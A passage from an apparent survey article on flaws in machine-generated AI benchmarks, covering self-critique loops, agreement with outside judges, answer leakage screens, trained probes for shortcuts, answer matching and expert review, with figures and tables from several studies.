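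This fits the small effect of paraphrasing in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, and suggests that a model's own style is a minor problem in English-language benchmarks. But self-bias detects only flaws that help the model that wrote the benchmark more than other models, so it misses a style that all models share. For example, if the correct option is usually the longest and every solver exploits this, all the scores rise together and self-bias stays near zero.

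### CLAIM's evaluator and three outside judges

Chen and colleagues gave 390 items to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B to see whether these models would reach the same verdicts as CLAIM's commercial evaluator. The sample contained 100 items of each of three types, plus 30 of each type that the evaluator had failed. The three models did not see the evaluator's verdicts and used their own short rubric, which covered wrong or incomplete answer keys, ambiguous questions, and poor fit with the grade or curriculum standard.

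The outside judges agreed with the evaluator on 77% to 79% of the items, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.33 and 0.43. Kappa fell to about 0.13 after the researchers reweighted the sample to match production, where only a few percent of items fail. The judges agreed no better with each other. Kappa was 0.40 between Gemini and GPT-5.1, and about 0.1 between either of them and Qwen, which accepted almost everything.

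These figures do not measure how much the generator's and critic's blind spots overlap. In CLAIM, the critic is the generator acting as a hostile reviewer, and the evaluator comes later. A low kappa also does not mean that the judges have independent blind spots, because they may apply different standards, and some may be poor judges, as Qwen seems to be.

Of the gap-fill items that the evaluator had passed, 9.9% were rejected by both Gemini and GPT-5.1, compared with 1.0% of the multiple-choice items. The most common reason was that the key left out an acceptable answer, which accounted for 12 of GPT-5.1's 13 rejections and 18 of Gemini's 31. The hostile review's completeness attack is meant to catch this flaw. If the outside judges are right, the generator missed those answers both when it wrote the key and when it reviewed it for omissions. Nobody has checked these rejections against human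 experts, so the two judges may be wrongly counting some words as acceptable.

### What repeated audits leave behind

More rounds of audit do not remove all flaws equally, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 of 100 items are flawed. Fifteen have a flaw that the critic catches 90% of the time, such as a grammatical mismatch between the question and an option. The other five have a flaw that it catches only 10% of the time, such as a false belief that it shares with the generator. The developer audits all 100 items in each round, every repair succeeds, and no repair adds a new flaw. After n rounds,

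15 × 0.1ⁿ + 5 × 0.9ⁿ

flawed items remain on average.

| Round | Items flagged | Easy-to-see flaws left | Hard-to-see flaws left | All flaws left | Share that is hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 15 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| 1 | 14.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 4.05 | 4.2 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 3.65 | 3.7 | over 99% |

Three rounds of the loop remove more than 80% of the flawed items. Almost all of the 3.7 that remain have the flaw that this critic is bad at finding, so its objections fall from 14 per batch to about one in every two batches. A developer who watches only those objections might wrongly conclude that the benchmark is nearly clean.

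The example overstates how well the loop works because it assumes that each new audit could catch flaws the earlier ones missed. If the critic missed the same items every time, the total would stay at 6.0 after the first round. It would also stay there if the loop stopped as soon as the critic accepted an item, because the missed items would never get a second audit.

The average quality of the items also doesn't show which models benefit from the remaining flaws. If those flaws are answer keys that are wrong because of a common false belief, models that repeat the error gain points and models that answer correctly lose them.

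### Why one model can still catch its own flaws

A model may write a flaw into an item and still recognise it when asked. Writing an item means satisfying many constraints at once, while an audit can check them one at a time. The CLAIM team measured this difference in a companion paper, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, models received 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fit. As model size rose from 3 to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. The words and the rule were the same in both tasks, so judging each word separately could improve on the list.

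These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap between judging and writing in this kind of task shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. Checking may therefore add less for current reasoning models when the rule is clear, because they follow it better the first time.

Specific criteria also help. A model may miss that the correct option is twice as long as the others, but it can compare their lengths when a criterion calls for it. Its stylistic preferences then matter less, because it is making a particular comparison instead of judging the question as a whole. The gains in *LiveClin* also came with o3 as both generator and critic, though the critic could use the case report to correct errors about the patient instead of relying on its own knowledge.

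The companion paper also found that, when errors were planted in answer keys, models detected wrongly included words six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on clean keys, the detection rates were about 30% and 9%, and the 9% rate was not clearly above zero. A critic can test a wrongly included word because the word is on the page, but to notice a missing word it has to think of the word, which the generator has just failed to do. Sets that a model built by proposing many candidates and then checking each one were no better than those it wrote in one go.

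Goel and colleagues suggest that the advantage of checking over writing may be larger when the two models differ, but they did not test this.

The case for a single model is therefore strong for flaws that are visible in the item or its source, named by a criterion and recognisable to the model, such as mirror cues, uneven option lengths and quotations that do not match the source. It is weak for missing answers, cues that no criterion mentions and factual errors that the model has learned and the source does not correct. A criterion such as "the key must be factually correct" would not catch the error in the planet item, because a critic that had learned the same error would accept Mercury as the key.

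## Which changes make the check more independent?

Better criteria can't correct a false belief that the critic and the generator share. Developers have therefore tried to change the check itself, mostly by controlling what information each model receives and by having solvers attempt an item instead of judging it. They already use many of these remedies, but few have compared their benchmark with one built without them.

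### Hiding the answer from the writer

A reviser who doesn't know the key can't make an item's options more revealing, as the inequality for blind rewriting showed. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) applies the same idea to the wording of questions. The benchmark tests models that use tools to search the records of a simulated company, which has 72 people and 22,530 logged events over 60 days. Because the company is simulated, a program can derive every answer from the log. Perspective questions ask whether a person could have known something on a given date. Counterfactual questions ask whether an event would have happened without an earlier one, and Silence questions ask whether an expected step took place.

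A language model writes only the wording of the question. It receives surface details such as the person, date, event type and phrasing style, but never the answer. A program then rejects any wording that contains the answer, a document's identifier or a phrase that hints at the answer. If the model keeps failing, the program uses a fixed template.

Let Y be the answer, S the details that the writer receives and Z the finished wording. Because the writer sees only S,

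I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; S),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells us about another. The wording can't reveal more than S does, but S itself may reveal a lot. If 90% of serious incidents in the log led to a written review, anyone can guess whether a particular one did, however neutral the question. Flynt therefore balances the answers to the Perspective and Silence questions and caps the number of questions per person and event type.

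The rejection step weakens the guarantee because it uses the answer. For example, if wordings for "yes" questions failed more often, seeing the template would suggest that the answer is "yes".

Flynt gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro the 96 questions twice, once with search tools and once with nothing but the question.

| Questions | Answer score, question only | Answer score, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.200 | 0.214 |
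| Counterfactual | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| Silence | 0.487 | 0.359 |

The model did better without any evidence on two of the three kinds of question. Flynt considers the 0.487 close to chance and attributes the other two question-only scores largely to regularities in the phrasing. The Counterfactual result may have another cause. Those questions come from causal links in the log, and Flynt doesn't mention balancing their answers, so "yes, it would have changed" may usually earn some credit. In one case, the agent with tools rejected a real link because the two events seemed to concern different topics.

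That kind of cue comes from the choice of questions, so hiding the answers from the writer can't remove it. Flynt also did not include a version whose writer knew the answers, so the benefit of hiding them remains unmeasured.

### Fixing the answer before the question

*MMArch* (Du, An and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently to build a benchmark of 1,212 short-answer questions about figures in architecture and engineering papers. A planner model picks a sentence about a figure from the source paper and condenses it into an answer of at most ten tokens (words or parts of words). A writer model then composes a question for that fixed answer. The question doesn't contain the answer and takes at least two steps of reading the figure.

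This writer has the answer and can still leak it through the wording. Freezing the answer guards against a different fault, in which one model invents the question and answer together and changes the answer to fit. If the planet item had started from a sentence in an astronomy text, the key would have been Venus, as long as the planner read the sentence correctly.

The pipeline also discards faulty candidates instead of repairing them. This avoids revisions like the one that turned "copper" into "thin copper plates nailed over felt", but it wastes a lot of material. Du and colleagues screened roughly 10,000 papers to get their 1,212 items. They did not compare the frozen answers with answers from a model that wrote both the question and the answer, so the effect on the answer keys is unknown.

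### Solvers with no memory of the construction

A memoryless solver attempts the finished item in a new session. It has no access to the drafts, the answer key, or the generator's reasoning, so these can't bias its answer. If its answer differs from the key, the developer investigates or discards the item.

A solver that shares the generator's false belief would still appear to confirm a wrong key, such as Mercury in the planet item. Solvers from several vendors reduce this risk, but by less than their number suggests. With the average error correlation of 0.36 found for the product-labelling judges, the formula for effective votes gives

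4/(1 + 3 × 0.36) ≈ 1.9

independent votes for a panel of four.

Few items may survive a strict process. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from clinical genomics, where doctors interpret a patient's genetic findings. It turned 323 published cancer case reports into test cases. Several models helped generate questions and control their quality, and experts reviewed the results. Only 45 cases remained, about 14%. That figure includes rejections by both models and experts, so it doesn't measure what the models contributed.

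*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, includes a small direct test in which an independent solver answered repaired items from the corrected text, without seeing the stored answers. Of the 67 items with a grading record, 20 have a verdict from this blind check, and 19 of those verdicts matched the stored answer. With so few items, the true mismatch rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. A critic loop could run the same check after every revision to catch cases where the revision changed the correct answer but not the stored one.

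Where a rule determines the answer, the solver can be an ordinary program. For each task family in *DecisionPivot* (2026), someone who had not read the code that generates the items wrote a separate solver, and the solvers' answers matched all 600 keys. Two programmers are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, but they may misread an ambiguous rule the same way. *DecisionPivot* therefore used human reviewers to check whether the text of each case was clear.

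### Solvers that lack the evidence

Giving a solver the full item can expose a wrong key, but the developer has to withhold the evidence to test whether the item leaks its answer. Du and colleagues had a solver attempt each candidate eight times with the figure, four times with only the question and twice with only the figure's caption. They discarded the item if any of the six attempts without the figure succeeded, or if at least five of the eight with it did. They sent items that the solver never got right to experts, since the keys might be wrong.

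If a solver without the figure has a chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a leaking item survives all six with probability

(1 − p)⁶.

This is about 2% for p = 0.5 but 53% for p = 0.1, so the screen catches strong leaks and misses many weak ones. The solver also had its reasoning switched off in these attempts, so a model that reasons at length might recover more answers from the text.

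The same rule would be far too strict for multiple choice, where six blind guesses among four options include at least one success 82% of the time. *MemEye* (2026), a test of visual memory, has a rule at the opposite extreme. Two models answer each item with its options in four different orders, first without the images and later with very short captions in their place. The developers flag the item only if both models are right in all four orders. Guessing would almost never produce eight correct answers, but an item with a leak that lets each model succeed 80% of the time would be flagged only about 17% of the time if the attempts were independent. *MemEye* also flags items that both models still can't answer when given all the visual evidence.

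Changing the order of the options also matters for measuring difficulty. *ToolGate* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions meant to require tools, at first used a fixed order. The generator placed the right answer under certain letters more often, and the model that screened for difficulty chose certain letters more often when it guessed. Where these letters didn't match, an item looked hard for reasons unrelated to the science.

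Ovcharov's exam for judges is the best test of whether such screening carries over to other models. Ovcharov had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer each item eight times from the options alone, and dropped any item it got right at least five times. On a sample of the dropped items, eleven of twelve other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% with the question hidden, so these items contained cues that most models can use. On the remaining items, most of the twelve did no better than their preference for certain answer positions would predict. The main exception was GPT-5.6, which still solved about half of them. Ovcharov advises developers to screen with several models from different vendors and accept that fewer items will survive.

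Replacing the distractors was not a simple fix either. Ovcharov swapped them for correct answers to other questions from the same area of law, so that every option was real law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. Ovcharov calls this set just as exploitable, since a solver could invert the cue. But a solver that avoids Sonnet's choice and picks at random among the other three options would be right (1 − 0.168)/3 ≈ 28% of the time, barely better than guessing. A trained probe might do better, but nobody has run one on these items.

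### Training a probe on the test set

Screening with existing models misses patterns that a solver could learn from the benchmark itself. Brown and colleagues propose to look for them by "training on the test set" before release. Their method is a trained probe with cross-validation, which means that every question gets a score from a model that did not train on it:

1. Divide the questions at random into five groups.
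2. Train a language model on the text and answers of four groups, without any images or videos.
3. Have it answer the fifth group, and give each question x a score s(x). For multiple choice, this is the probability that the model assigns to the right option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's number is.
4. Repeat until each group has been the fifth once.
5. Remove the questions with the highest scores, train again on what is left, and continue until the scores are low enough or a set number of questions is gone.

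The average of s(x) estimates how much of the benchmark a model can answer without looking. Brown and colleagues separate learned patterns from prior knowledge by subtracting the score the same model got before training. The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, with gains calculated from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (room layouts in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
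| CV-Bench (counting and positions in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Before training, the model scored about the same on VSI-Bench and MMStar, so prompting alone would have made them look equally free of shortcuts. The model's score on MMMU did not improve with training, but this doesn't show that MMMU requires the images. GPT-4o can answer 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without them, apparently from general knowledge rather than from patterns in the test.

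A second probe reveals some of the patterns. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it uses hand-made features such as an object's typical size. VSI-Bench includes questions about the longest dimension of objects in a room. Its dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a solver that has learned this average hardly needs the video.

Besides the hand-written rules, Brown and colleagues tried automatic pruning with the random forest's scores. They judged it by how much better a trained model scored with the video than without it. This gap should widen if pruning removes the right questions.

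| Pruning of VSI-Bench | Questions removed | Gap | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| Automatic, multiple-choice and numerical questions ranked separately | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Automatic, within each question type | 54.0% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Hand-written rules | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The second row shows the risk of relying on the test used in the loop. The forest's average score for multiple-choice questions fell from 0.337 after the first 200 removals to 0.270 after 1,000, so the benchmark looked much cleaner by that measure. But the gap, the outside measure, had barely changed and was no wider than before pruning.

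Pruning with the hand-written rules also partly reduced what a different kind of probe could find. The model whose score without the video fell to 32.0% was an outside test, because it had trained on 10,000 separate questions from the same templates. Without that training, it scored 20.3% on the pruned set, so the training still taught it a good deal about answering without the video.

There is reason to doubt this for automatic pruning. The language-model probe removed 200 questions and the forest removed 1,000, but only 68 questions were in both sets. Two unrelated selections of those sizes from the 5,130 questions would share about 39 (200 × 1,000/5,130). Pruning with the forest would therefore leave about two thirds of the questions that the language model would have removed. The comparison is slightly unfair because the forest ranked questions by s(x) and the language model ranked them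 by its gain from training. But even when Llama 3 8B replaced Qwen2-7B, about 40% of the 1,000 questions with the largest gains were different. Brown and colleagues did not run their full method again on the pruned benchmark.

Running the procedure on all of VSI-Bench takes only about 36 minutes on one H200 graphics processor. Its larger drawback is that it changes the mix of skills the benchmark measures. The hand-written rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about directions but only 2.3% of the easy ones.

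The probe could also serve as the fresh test on a critic loop's drafts and revised items. Items from the same source document should stay in one group, or the probe may score higher because it learned facts about the document. When Brown and colleagues grouped questions by scene, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, though the language model's gain hardly changed. If a loop produces only a few hundred items, they may be too few to train a probe.

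### Removing the options

If the options give the answer away, the developer can drop them and use answer matching, which Chandak and colleagues recommend. The solver gets only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether this answer means the same as the reference in the context of the question, which doesn't require knowing whether the reference is true.

Chandak and colleagues first tested this on difficult competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, where a program can reliably check free answers. They measured each method's agreement with that check using Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 when it compared answers with the reference, but only 0.72 without it. A matcher with just 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because solvers picked the right option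 on problems they could not solve without the options. Some of these successes came from shortcuts, and others from lucky guesses or legitimate elimination.

People graded the free-form answers to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against the reference answers. The better matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Removing the answer options lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points and changed the ranking of some models on both benchmarks.

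Matching didn't cost more than multiple choice over the 17 models tested. Solvers wrote longer answers when they had options, often because they solved the problem first and then went through the options when none fitted, and this extra text cost more than running the matcher. The main drawback was that more than half the questions had to be dropped because they were too vague without their options or had several right answers. A generator that writes questions for matching from the start could avoid much of this loss and wouldn't have to invent distractors.

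Answer matching removes cues that come from comparing options, such as one copper option among three woods, but not cues elsewhere in the item. "Badge of ____" has no options, and the hepatitis question is just as easy without them. In the VSI-Bench results, training without the video raised the score on numerical questions by 21.9 points and on multiple-choice questions by 13.6. The two scores use different scales, but open-answer questions can clearly have strong patterns too. Answer matching also doesn't correct a wrong key, so a solver that answers Venus would lose the point if the reference is Mercury.

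The matcher introduces its own weakness, because a solver might pass by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test this. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, because a model that does well only under matching would be suspect.

A less drastic change is to keep the options but move their content into the question. In the four-option items of LEXam, a benchmark from Swiss law exams, the question lists several statements and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii". Ovcharov found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on these items with the question hidden, slightly below chance. But a choices-only test can't detect cues in the wording of the legal claims here, because it hides the question. A solver that sees the question might still recognise false statements by their style.

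### Bringing in people

Human reviewers don't necessarily share the models' false beliefs, and specialists can judge whether a question is fair. In *MMArch*, three professional architects and engineers all had to approve an item before it entered the benchmark. If each reviewer independently overlooked a given flaw 30% of the time, all three would miss it in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases. But requiring unanimity would also reject 27% of sound items if each reviewer independently objected to 10% of them.

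A different panel of experts then took the test and scored 94.6%, compared with 51.7% for GPT-5.5. If experts always lose the point when the key is wrong, no more than about 5% of the keys can be wrong. Du and colleagues conclude that shortcuts can't explain the gap between people and models. Their screening makes a large leak less likely, but any shortcut that survived would raise the models' scores and make the gap look smaller than it is. Testing the 18 models without the figures would show how much of their scores depends on such shortcuts.

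Expert approval doesn't guarantee that other specialists will agree. For the cancer cases that passed review in Zheng and colleagues' study, the expert panel accepted only 31.1% of the conclusions clinicians reached without AI. It accepted 64.4% when clinicians used the researchers' AI assistant, so many of the cases were probably hard rather than unanswerable. The scores don't show whether the remaining failures came from difficulty or from debatable answer keys.

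Human time is the main limit. Chandak and colleagues' graders needed more than a minute per answer even with the reference answer available, so 800 answers would take one person over 13 hours. Writing questions costs much more, as the physicians' bill in *LiveClin* showed. People are also poor at noticing patterns spread over thousands of items. It would therefore make sense to use programs and solvers for the repetitive checks and save the experts for disputed answer keys and unclear wording.

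In the table, "tested" means that an experiment, in this section or an earlier one, gives some evidence that the remedy finds or reduces the flaw. "Untested" means that the remedy should help but its separate effect is unknown. A dash means that the remedy does little or nothing about the flaw.

| Remedy | Cue in the options | Cue in the question or other visible text | Pattern across many items | Wrong key | Ambiguous wording |
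|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the answer from the writer | – | Untested | – | – | – |
| Fix the answer before the question | – | – | – | Untested | – |
| Memoryless solver with the full item | – | – | – | Tested on 20 items | Untested |
| Solver without the question or evidence | Tested, but stronger models still find cues | Untested | – | – | – |
| Trained probe and pruning | Tested | Tested | Tested | – | – |
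| Free answers matched to a reference | Tested | – | – | – | – |
| Human review | Untested | Untested | – | Tested | Tested |
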